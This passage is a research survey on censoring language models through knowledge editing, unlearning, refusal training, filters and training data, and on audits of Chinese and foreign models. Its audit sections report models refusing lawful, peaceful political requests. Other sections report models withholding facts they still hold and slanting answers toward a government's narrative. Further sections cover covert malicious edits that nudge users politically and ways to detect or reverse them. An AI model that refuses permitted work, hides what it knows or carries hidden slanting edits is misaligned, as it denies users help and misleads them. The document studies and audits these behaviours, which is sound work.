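Editing gives a model a new answer, while machine unlearning aims to take the old one away. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, define the two goals for a question *x* whose old answer is *y*:

- **Editing:** *f*_new(*x*) = *y\**, where *y\** is the answer that the editor chose.
- **Unlearning:** *f*_new(*x*) ≠ *y*.

Editing or unlearning a fact should leave the model's answers to all other questions unchanged. Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one that was never trained on the data.

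*Editing as Unlearning* treats unlearning as an edit in which the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". In a test on Llama 2 with 40 real-world facts, AlphaEdit reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones to 0.08 on facts it should forget, while the overlap was 0.69 on facts it should keep. The best-balanced of the ordinary unlearning methods scored 0.30 and 0.62. ROME scored 0.01 and 0.04, so it had ruined the model. Editing a model to refuse could also help a Chinese provider pass the national standard's refusal test.

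Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a stricter test using TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, because a model can know about them only from the benchmark's training data. They tried to make Llama 2 forget a tenth of the material and compared the edited model with a copy that had never seen that tenth.

The edits used three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive one. In one evasive answer, the model says it has no information about an author's books and recommends *Pride and Prejudice* instead. Of the editing methods, ROME changes the model's weights, IKE puts examples of the new answer into the prompt, and WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory.

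| Method | Forget quality | Usefulness on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that never saw the material | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| WISE, evasive answer | below 0.001 | 0.612 |
| Gradient difference, an ordinary unlearning method | below 0.001 | 0.589 |

Forget quality is the *p*-value of a statistical test, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the edited model and the copy. Only ROME with "dummy" and IKE with a wrong answer scored above 0.05. ROME did so by badly damaging much of the model, and IKE leaves the weights unchanged, so a downloaded model would not include its edits. WISE scored low partly because the set-up did not apply its edits when the model wrote answers.

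Of the three replacement answers, the evasive one is closest to political deflection, and no method passed with it. When ROME inserted wrong or evasive answers, the model could no longer respond to some questions. These results are poor evidence about MEMIT, which Hossain and Kagal did not test and which Meng and colleagues designed for large batches of edits. But they show that replacing many answers with plausible alternatives can be harder than replacing them with a meaningless word.

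### Removing information and suppressing answers

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal means that chosen training data no longer influences the weights. Suppression means that the model or the system around it is less likely to produce certain content. The only straightforward way to guarantee removal is to train a new model without the data. Most methods for generative models, including editing, only suppress content.

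A model can retain information that an edit was meant to suppress. Hossain and Kagal cite a 2023 study by Patil and colleagues, who used ROME and MEMIT to delete sensitive facts, then recovered them by examining the models' internal signals and by rewording the questions. A model edited to say that the aim of the Lantern March was a harvest might still contain information about its true aim.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a close likeness of him because its training data included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World.

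Suppose a developer tries to remove a protest called the Lantern March from a model's knowledge by deleting every document that names it and training a new model. The remaining documents may still report that a newspaper closed that week, that several activists went to prison, and that families hold a vigil on the same date each year. A capable model could infer from these that the police had crushed a protest. Deleting those documents too would remove information about the newspaper, the activists and perhaps much of the city's recent history. Bogen and colleagues describe this dilemma with Spider-Man, where deleting only his pictures removes too little and deleting everything about spiders, comic books, and the colors red and blue removes too much.

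Removed information can also come back through the prompt. If a user pastes in a foreign news report about the march and asks for a summary, the model can work from the report, whatever its weights contain. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "ununlearning". A filter could block the report, but the censor would have to keep a description of the march so that the filter could recognise it.

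Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models can rebuild removed abilities from harmless knowledge, and that a little further training often restores what they have unlearned. They consider unlearning most promising for specific, identifiable pieces of personal data and least promising for broad abilities. By analogy, a censor would have a better chance of removing a little-known dissident's biography than a model's understanding of why people protest.

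These arguments concern guarantees, which privacy or safety rules may require but a censor can do without. If most people ask one direct question and believe the answer, an edit that changes only that answer achieves most of what the censor wants. The limits matter more when the censor wants to stop journalists, researchers or activists, who will ask follow-up questions, switch languages or supply their own documents.

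### Malicious edits and how to find them

Meng and colleagues warn in both of their 2022 papers that others could use their methods to insert false information. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the danger is serious because editing takes little computation, is easy to do and is hard to notice. Free software lets people with little programming experience edit a model, and MEMIT can change ten facts in a seven-billion-weight Llama model in less than three minutes. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues imagine someone publishing a model that is better at summarising news but also contains edits that nudge users towards a political view. Platforms that host open-weight models do not check whether a model results from the training its publisher describes.

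The reviewed misuse experiments cover hidden triggers, bias, misinformation and ways around safety training. In one, inserting a single biased sentence made a model more biased in other categories. The bias experiments concern gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. None of the experiments simulates a government removing a political event. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise sorts the risks into misinformation, bias and safety violations. An accurate account of a protest that omits a shooting there does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The research supports the claim that a state could use knowledge editing for censorship, but it documents no case of one doing so.

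Youssef and colleagues are mainly concerned with outsiders and rogue employees. One of their proposals is to train models that break when edited without a private key held by the developer or other trusted organisations. That would stop outsiders from tampering with a model, but it wouldn't prevent state-directed censorship if the developer made the edit and held the key. A public record of every change would help more if someone other than the developer could verify it.

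Edits can leave traces in the weights. ROME adds multiples of the same row of numbers to every row of the matrix, which tends to make the rows more alike. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to find the layer that was changed, and uses the edited matrix to identify the kind of fact edited. An investigator with the original weights could subtract the original matrix from the edited one to see the change directly. The added row is proportional to (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, so in principle the investigator could then multiply it by *C* to recover the direction of the key and compare that with the keys of suspected names.

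Youssef and colleagues review earlier work in which Youssef and co-authors trained simple classifiers to recognise edited facts from a model's internal signals and output probabilities. The classifiers worked best on edits made with methods like ROME and MEMIT. They need examples of edited facts to learn from and a list of facts to check, so an investigator would have to suspect that facts about the Lantern March had been edited before testing them.

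A large MEMIT edit does not have ROME's simple rank-one form, and further training could make edits by either method harder to detect. Without the original weights, outsiders looking for edits would have to rely mostly on the model's answers.

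## Audits of censored models in use

Outsiders who suspect that a company has censored its model can usually examine only the model's answers. Since 2022, journalists and researchers have put politically sensitive prompts to Chinese models and, in most cases, to foreign ones for comparison. They have found blocked prompts, refusals, missing facts and answers that repeat the Chinese government's position. The main audits do not trace any of this to concept editing, but their methods were very unlikely to identify an edit.

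### Image systems

Baidu, the Chinese search company, released a demo of its image generator ERNIE-ViLG in August 2022, a year before China's Interim Measures took effect. MIT Technology Review tested it for *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022) and found that it rejected prompts containing certain words, including the names of Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong, "revolution", and "climb walls", an expression for getting around China's internet controls. The demo accepted "democracy" and "government" on their own but rejected "democracy Middle East" and "British government". It would not draw Tiananmen Square. It also rejected the name of Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, so the blocked words apparently served the company's interests as well as the state's.

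A filter like this is easy to notice. The demo at first displayed a message that it had found sensitive words, and by 12 September the message was only that the prompt did not meet the rules. A tester could work out much of the list of blocked words by trying one word at a time. An edit to the weights would not have produced a rejection message. The test doesn't show whether the model behind the filter could draw Tiananmen Square.

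Other image models describe pictures in words. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models of this kind, seven Chinese and two foreign. The tests used 200 pictures on ten politically sensitive topics, altered versions of 14 famous images, and text prompts that named a subject without showing it. The models gave 21,708 answers, half to prompts in Chinese and half to prompts in English.

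Two AI judges scored each answer separately for refusal and for "state-aligned framing", meaning that it advances the government's official narrative. One such answer described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade". Others described a detention facility as a training centre and the flag of the Republic of China as "a flag of Taiwan Province".

| Models | Language of the prompt | State-aligned answers | Refusals |
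|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Chinese | English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Foreign | Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Foreign | English | 1.6% | 3.6% |

An auditor who counted only refusals would have seen little difference between the two groups. A keyword search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 per cent of the refusals but only 4.6 per cent of the state-aligned answers.

The size of the gap between Chinese and foreign models depends on the judge. These figures come from Claude Opus 4.7, which labelled Chinese models' answers state-aligned 3.2 times as often as foreign models' answers. The ratio is 1.6 when GPT-5.5 or a panel of three human experts judges the answers. With only nine models, the gap is not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran. The true rates are probably higher in both groups, because each AI judge missed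 more than half of the answers that the human majority labelled state-aligned.

The pictures included 45 that are politically relevant but acceptable in China, such as the official portrait of Mao. On these, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points on the 155 sensitive pictures. A general difference in ability should have affected both sets. However, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the difference between the two gaps was only half as large and no longer statistically significant.

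The move from refusal to reframing in the paper's title comes from four generations of a single family, Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Released | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Four models are too few to establish a trend. Four numbers can fall in 24 orders, two of which run steadily up or down, so even a perfect trend has a *p*-value of 2/24, or 0.083. "From refusal to reframing" also describes only part of the change. Between the first model and the last, refusals fell by 4.4 points while state-aligned answers rose by 28.2, so most of the added state-aligned answers did not replace refusals.

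Some of the rise may come from models becoming more capable. The typical answer grew from 203 characters to 806, which leaves more room for slant. Models also can't reframe an event they don't recognise. When the researchers named a subject in words, 36.5 per cent of answers were state-aligned, compared with 9.8 per cent when they showed a picture of the same subject. If newer models recognise more of the pictures, they will give slanted answers more often, even if their developer hasn't changed how they handle political subjects.

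### Refusals and omissions in text

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish two ways a model can keep information from a user. Hard censorship is an open refusal, an error message or a stock reply. Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out or plays down something important. They use "censorship" without assuming that anyone intended it.

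Pan and Xu mainly measured hard censorship, in which a model refuses to answer. They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and individually blocked pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

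Of the four Chinese models, only ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect. Its low rate fits the idea that the rules led companies to censor more, but one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

They also counted completely wrong answers, which DeepSeek gave about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they scored. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Editing a model's facts about Liu could well produce such an answer, but language models in 2023 also invented biographies without being edited. In a clear case of soft censorship, a model asked about internet censorship left out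 the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law.

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Pan and Xu used the programming interface, and the websites may have further restrictions. On Ernie Bot's site, some questions ended the conversation and erased it from the user's history.

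Noels and colleagues covered more countries. They studied answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3 per cent were refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often for people born in China than for others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often for people from the United States and other developed countries. A model that avoids discussing politicians from its developer's country may therefore be following the company's policy rather than a government's.

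Agreement among the models set the standard for measuring soft censorship. If at least 80 per cent of models linked a person to a particular crime, human-rights issue or development goal, leaving it out counted as an omission. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them. However, only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had a crime that enough models mentioned, so a single person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were Western, which biases the standard. Models that write short answers also leave out more about everyone.

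DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so auditors can also compare its answers with its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a University of Southern California study, asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The model returned an error or nothing for 12 topics (1.9 per cent). For another 72 (about 11 per cent), its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 harmless topics.

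This shows that the answer sometimes omits a subject that appears in the reasoning. It doesn't show how much the model knows, since the words the team counted were already in the prompt. An answer could also count as censored if it discussed the topic in different words.

The team then gave R1's reasoning to its sister model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's own answers lacked the word "transparency" on 52 topics where V3 used it, and more often used "innovation", a word common in the party newspaper People's Daily. But V3 is a poor standard because it also gives stock political replies, as *R1dacted* found. V3 was also responding to a different text from R1, which could by itself change its word choice.

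Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a newer test on 28 September 2026, with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech website, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time. The figure was 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for the French model Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions.

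Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid foreign suppliers, so it gains from a result like this, though according to Jarvis AI it published its method and sample answers. "Balanced" is also a stricter test than "uncensored", and Claude's score of 70 per cent suggests that an answer can fail for reasons other than Chinese censorship.

Chinese models can give slanted answers even when the question is about another country. When asked about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 gave a fairly balanced account and then defended China's way of governing the internet. Jarvis AI compares this with *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). In that study, Chinese models used official phrases about "non-interference" when asked about human rights and opposition movements.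 Concept editing is an unlikely cause of such answers, because an edit acts on a chosen subject, whereas these phrases appear across many subjects.

Chinese models also differ from one another. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on hundreds of questions that the evaluation company Vals AI asked in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. But in *Europe, we have a problem*, the French commentator Mendès France (2026) questioned a GLM model that Mistral offers its customers and classed 64 per cent of its Chinese answers and 47 per cent of its English answers as propaganda or refusals.

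The results for DeepSeek vary just as much, with refusal rates ranging from 1.9 per cent to about two thirds. These audits used different versions, questions and definitions, so their rates may not be comparable.

### Changing only one part of a request

A high refusal rate may just mean that a model is cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tried to find out what models were cautious about by changing one part of a request at a time. Each of their 216 political requests concerned one of 18 policies, such as a tax reform. It asked either for help organising other people or for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. It either supported or opposed the government, and was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government differed between the three settings. Every activity was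 lawful and peaceful.

They sent the requests in English to ten models, including four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four from American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

| Requests | Refused by the Chinese models | Refused by the American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
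| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Research or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 41.7 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising others. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. For non-political activities, organising raised it by only 8 points, so the models were not simply avoiding all group activities.

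These priorities match those of the Chinese state. Liu and colleagues build on earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could help people act together. A government that fears unrest at home has little reason to care about a petition in Canada. A company that only wanted to avoid controversy would have no obvious reason to treat a peaceful pro-government rally as riskier than an essay criticising the government.

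However, the models are less selective than the censors in that research. They refused 42 per cent of the requests for solitary criticism of the government, which involves no organising. In a separate test in Chinese, three of the four models classified all the requests, and they correctly labelled 95 per cent of the solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation. An inability to tell the difference therefore does not explain the refusals. A developer may prefer its model to refuse too much if the penalty for a forbidden answer would harm the developer more than an unhelpful answer would.

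The American models complicate this explanation because they also refused more often when a request was set in China or involved organising, even though their developers do not need Beijing's approval. The developers may have trained their models to be careful about activities that could endanger a user, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data. The much larger effects in the Chinese models still need explaining, but the experiment cannot show how much of them comes from Chinese regulation.

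Liu and colleagues also compared the two countries' models on political requests that could serve an authoritarian government and on other harmful requests, such as help with hacking. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The changes within each model are therefore much better evidence than the comparison between countries.

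Repeating the experiment in Chinese produced almost the same effect for organising, 29 points, but the effect of setting a request in China fell from 62 points to about 20. The Chinese models also redirected the user or gave heavily qualified help in 23 per cent of their Chinese answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting these deflections as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but did not remove it.

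### Censored training data as a rival explanation

A model can also pick up gaps and slant from censored or state-scripted training text, without any political decision by its developer. Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence that this happens. They found that state-scripted or state-curated material made up only 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a public training dataset, but this was about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of it.

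They then trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model whose original training data included little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese text. Training on 6,400 state-scripted articles made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and referred to "people's democracy".

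Commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports the same of GPT-4o and Claude Opus in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, Waight and colleagues found that models portrayed a government more favourably in its own language where the state had more control over the media. This result is a correlation, and they say that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

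Chinese is written in simplified characters in mainland China and in traditional characters in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Noels and colleagues, early work by Ahmed and Knockel found that Western models avoided subjects banned in China when the prompt was in simplified characters but not when it was in traditional ones. Since the language is the same, the most likely cause is the text the models were trained on in each script.

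In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) built a classifier that distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91 per cent accuracy. They used it to test popular models and found signs of what they call censorship bias in all of them. Because the classifier makes errors, its results are more reliable across many answers than for any single one.

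Mendès France reports that Mistral Medium, the default model in the French company's chatbot, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and in none of ten in French and English. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of 4 June 1989, sometimes citing Chinese law. Mistral has no obvious reason to apply Chinese law to its users in Europe, so its training data is a more likely cause than a political decision.

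Refusals that cite the law sound more like a Chinese chatbot than like state news, so they may come from training on text that other models have written. Developers often train models on such text. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 per cent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It linked these answers to about 3,500 examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million in the training data. Jarvis AI rightly treats this as Aleph Alpha's interpretation, since the link does not prove that the examples caused the answers.

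A model trained on another model's output doesn't always pick up its slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model's answer that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. The answer from a second model, which researchers had trained on the first one's output, was that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

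Pan and Xu tested the training-data explanation by comparing prompt languages. They found that switching languages changed the refusal rate far less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. With pictures, however, Yang and colleagues found differences of about the same size, 10.1 points for language and 8.9 for the model's origin.

The picture results suggest that training data strongly affects slant. Prompting in Chinese multiplied the odds of a state-aligned answer by about three in the Chinese models and about four in the foreign ones. Foreign developers have no duty to follow Chinese rules, so regulation is a poor explanation for a shift that is just as strong in their models. But the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of training data, because a company that teaches its model to refuse using mainly Chinese-language examples would also produce a model that is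 freer in English.

Some tests found no advantage to prompting in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, in which switching languages did not avoid the censorship. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that three models did worse in English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English, while Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer in English than in Chinese.

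Ko interprets this as deliberate propaganda aimed at English speakers, but the evidence for that is weak. A difference of one question in ten could easily be chance. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring alone. The Chinese questions were also in traditional characters, which appear mostly in text from Taiwan and Hong Kong, so a model might well do better on them than on simplified Chinese because of its training data alone.

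Training data explains slanted answers better than it explains refusals. Training on thousands of articles that praise the government can teach a model to praise it, but those articles contain no examples of a chatbot declining to answer, and they would not teach a model to reject a request to organise a pro-government rally. Several Chinese models have high refusal rates, which change sharply when the word "China" is added to an otherwise identical English request. This suggests further training or filters. Refusals copied from other chatbots could account for some of the pattern, and the Mistral case shows that a model can refuse for political reasons even if its developer is not subject to Chinese rules.

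### What an answer can show about its cause

The same answer can have several causes, and concept editing is rarely the only candidate.

| What the auditor sees | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| An error message | A filter |
| The same stock reply to many different prompts | A filter, or a reply learned in further training |
| A refusal in varying words | Refusal training, a factual edit that substitutes a refusal, or refusals copied from another model |
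| A slanted or incomplete answer | Training data, further training, hidden instructions from the operator, or an edit |
| A false biography, or a picture of the wrong person | An edit, too little training data, or an ordinary error |

Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and stock replies come from filters, and that refusals with varied wording come from further training. This is a sensible first guess but can be wrong, since DeepSeek-V3's stock replies also appeared outside its developer's own service.

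Running the weights on another computer, without the company's filters, is the most useful way to narrow the list of possible causes. If the censorship remains, its cause is in the weights. Yang and colleagues audited open-weight models, so anyone can repeat their audit this way, but the test is impossible with a closed model because its weights are not public. Even with open weights, the test would not separate the effects of training data, refusal training and editing, because all three change the same weights.

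The timing of an event can also help show how a model was censored. In July 2025 a scandal broke in China over food that had given hundreds of children lead poisoning. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek, asked about it at the time, answered that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health. An edit made before the scandal could not have targeted it. The answer could have come from a general tendency to reassure users about the government, whatever the scandal, or from a filter or instruction that the company had just updated.

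All these audits would probably miss an edit to an obscure target, because their questions come from lists of subjects already known to be sensitive, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and famous dissidents. If a company had removed a little-known local activist from its model, no auditor would think to ask about her. If someone did ask and the model gave no information about her, most people would assume that she was not famous enough.

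When a model doesn't answer a question, even about a well-known subject, researchers can't tell from that alone whether it lacks the information or withholds it. If DeepSeek's reasoning discusses a subject that its answer then avoids, that is some evidence that the model has the information, but many models don't show their reasoning. For those models, researchers have to examine or change the model itself to find out.

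## Whether censored models have lost the knowledge or withhold it

Researchers who have a model's weights can test whether it still holds censored information by running it without the company's filters, training it further, or changing its internal signals while it writes. If the missing information then appears and nobody supplied it, the weights must have held it. The results should differ depending on how the model was censored.

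| Cause of the missing answer | A downloaded copy, asked directly | Tests of the copy's internals | The model before the company's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the company's service | Answers | Find the information | Answers |
| Trained refusal | Refuses, deflects or repeats the official position | Find the information | Has the information |
| Edit that only redirects the answer | Gives the substitute answer | Often find traces of the old answer | Has the information |
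| Thorough erasure | Gives a wrong, vague or garbled answer | Find little or nothing | Has the information |
| Missing training data | Gives a wrong, vague or garbled answer | Find little or nothing | Lacks the information |

Here, a model "withholds" a fact if researchers can recover it from the weights but the model does not normally include it in its answers. The word implies nothing about intentions. Trained refusal and an edit that only redirects the answer can both leave a fact recoverable, so recovering it is evidence that it was neither thoroughly erased nor missing from the training data, but does not rule out every kind of editing.

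### Local copies and official websites

A filter is the easiest cause to test for, because it runs on the company's server and isn't included when someone downloads the model. *R1dacted* put its 10,030 political prompts to a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The copy clearly refused only 13 of them. The same model censored much more on Alibaba's chat website, though the study gives no rate. The extra censorship there most likely comes from a filter or from hidden instructions. The count covers only clear refusals, so the downloaded model might still give slanted answers.

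DeepSeek's R1 behaved differently. The 10,030 prompts were ones that R1 had already censored, so the researchers also tested it on 30 new questions about each of 96 sensitive subjects. For 66 of the subjects, R1 censored all 30 answers, typically by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock reply favourable to China. Local copies do this too, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain it.

When the researchers made R1 reason before answering, it answered 97.86 per cent of the 10,030 prompts. To check these answers for accuracy, they compared them with answers from R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had trained further to remove the censorship, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. One OpenAI model judged the original R1 more accurate in 58 per cent of 600 pairs of answers, and another did so in 62.5 per cent.

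R1-1776, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, while R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s. The judges only chose the better of two answers, so their percentages don't measure accuracy. But if R1 had lost Qin's biography, it probably would not have described him more accurately than a model with extra training on censored topics.

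R1 also summarised and translated censored articles without any sign of censorship, which suggests that direct questions trigger the censorship more readily than sensitive words do. The result shows little about what R1's weights contain, since the articles were in the prompt.

### Skipped reasoning in DeepSeek's smaller models

DeepSeek also released smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied the largest of these, DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on examples written by R1. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who worked on the study, also developed the concept-editing methods Erased Stable Diffusion and UCE. The researchers attributed the pattern they found to censorship tuning, further training that teaches a model to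 avoid certain subjects.

Researchers built a program that gets a model to list subjects it would avoid, then checks each one with ordinary requests. They first tried it on Tulu 3, whose refusal training is public, and it found about 30 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse. They then compared DeepSeek-R1-70B with Llama 3.3. Both refused many requests about crime and violence. DeepSeek's model also refused every group of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while Llama refused none of them.

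This comparison is especially useful because Llama 3.3 is the model DeepSeek modified. Llama could already discuss these subjects, so gaps in Chinese training data cannot explain why DeepSeek's version refuses. Further training must have added the refusals. That training could also have destroyed the knowledge, but in one of the study's examples the model gave a factual account of the Tiananmen protests after the researchers wrote the beginning of its reasoning.

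Rager and colleagues examined 300 answers from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals, and found that the model skipped its reasoning in 96 per cent of the refusals. It also skipped reasoning before some short, harmless answers and some long answers that followed the party's position. When the researchers forced it to skip reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Skipped reasoning is therefore a good sign of censorship but probably not its main cause.

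Rager and colleagues also tested a 70B version of R1-1776. At full precision it refused none of the political topics, but it refused ten groups of them when its weights were rounded to save memory. Perplexity had been running the rounded version in its commercial service and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Rounding cannot teach a model which subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, so Perplexity's retraining, which was meant to remove the censorship, must have only suppressed it.

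*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found the same skipping in three smaller models that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The study used 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party and 513 requests for harmful help.

| Size of model, in weights | Refused, political | Refused, harmful | Skipped reasoning, political | Skipped reasoning, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
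| 1.5 billion | 25% | 7% | 60% | 2% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 23% | 75% | 5% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 26% | 75% | 3% |

Depending on the model, between 33 and 44 per cent of the political answers skipped the reasoning but contained no refusal. These answers often followed the government's position.

Cyberey and Evans found an internal signal in the 7-billion-parameter model that closely tracked whether it would skip its reasoning. When they weakened the signal, the model reasoned normally and explained that the Tiananmen crackdown is taboo in China because of political suppression and censorship. This suggests that the information was in the weights, but the evidence is a set of example answers rather than a count of how often the method worked.

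Changing a signal can also change the opinion a model expresses. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the unmodified model repeated the one-China principle. After a moderate change it called the issue complex, and after a stronger one it described Taiwan as an independent nation. Taiwan's status is politically disputed, and the answer depended on how much the researchers changed the signal, so the last answer is not a hidden fact that they uncovered.

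In another experiment, strengthening a general refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B raised the average probability that the model refused a harmless everyday request from 1 to 100 per cent. The model had not lost the ability to answer these requests, so a refusal alone is not evidence that a model lacks the information.

The refusal rates in the table conflict with *R1dacted*, which found censorship in at most 0.3 per cent of answers from the same three models. *R1dacted* excluded every prompt that any of three foreign models flagged as unsafe, which probably left milder questions. DeepSeek also recommends a setting that makes its models reason every time, and using it in a test would have prevented most of the skipped reasoning. Either difference could explain much of the gap, so neither set of rates reliably shows how often users encounter this censorship.

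### Facts that return after unrelated training

The strongest evidence that Qwen models withhold facts comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compiled 90 test questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

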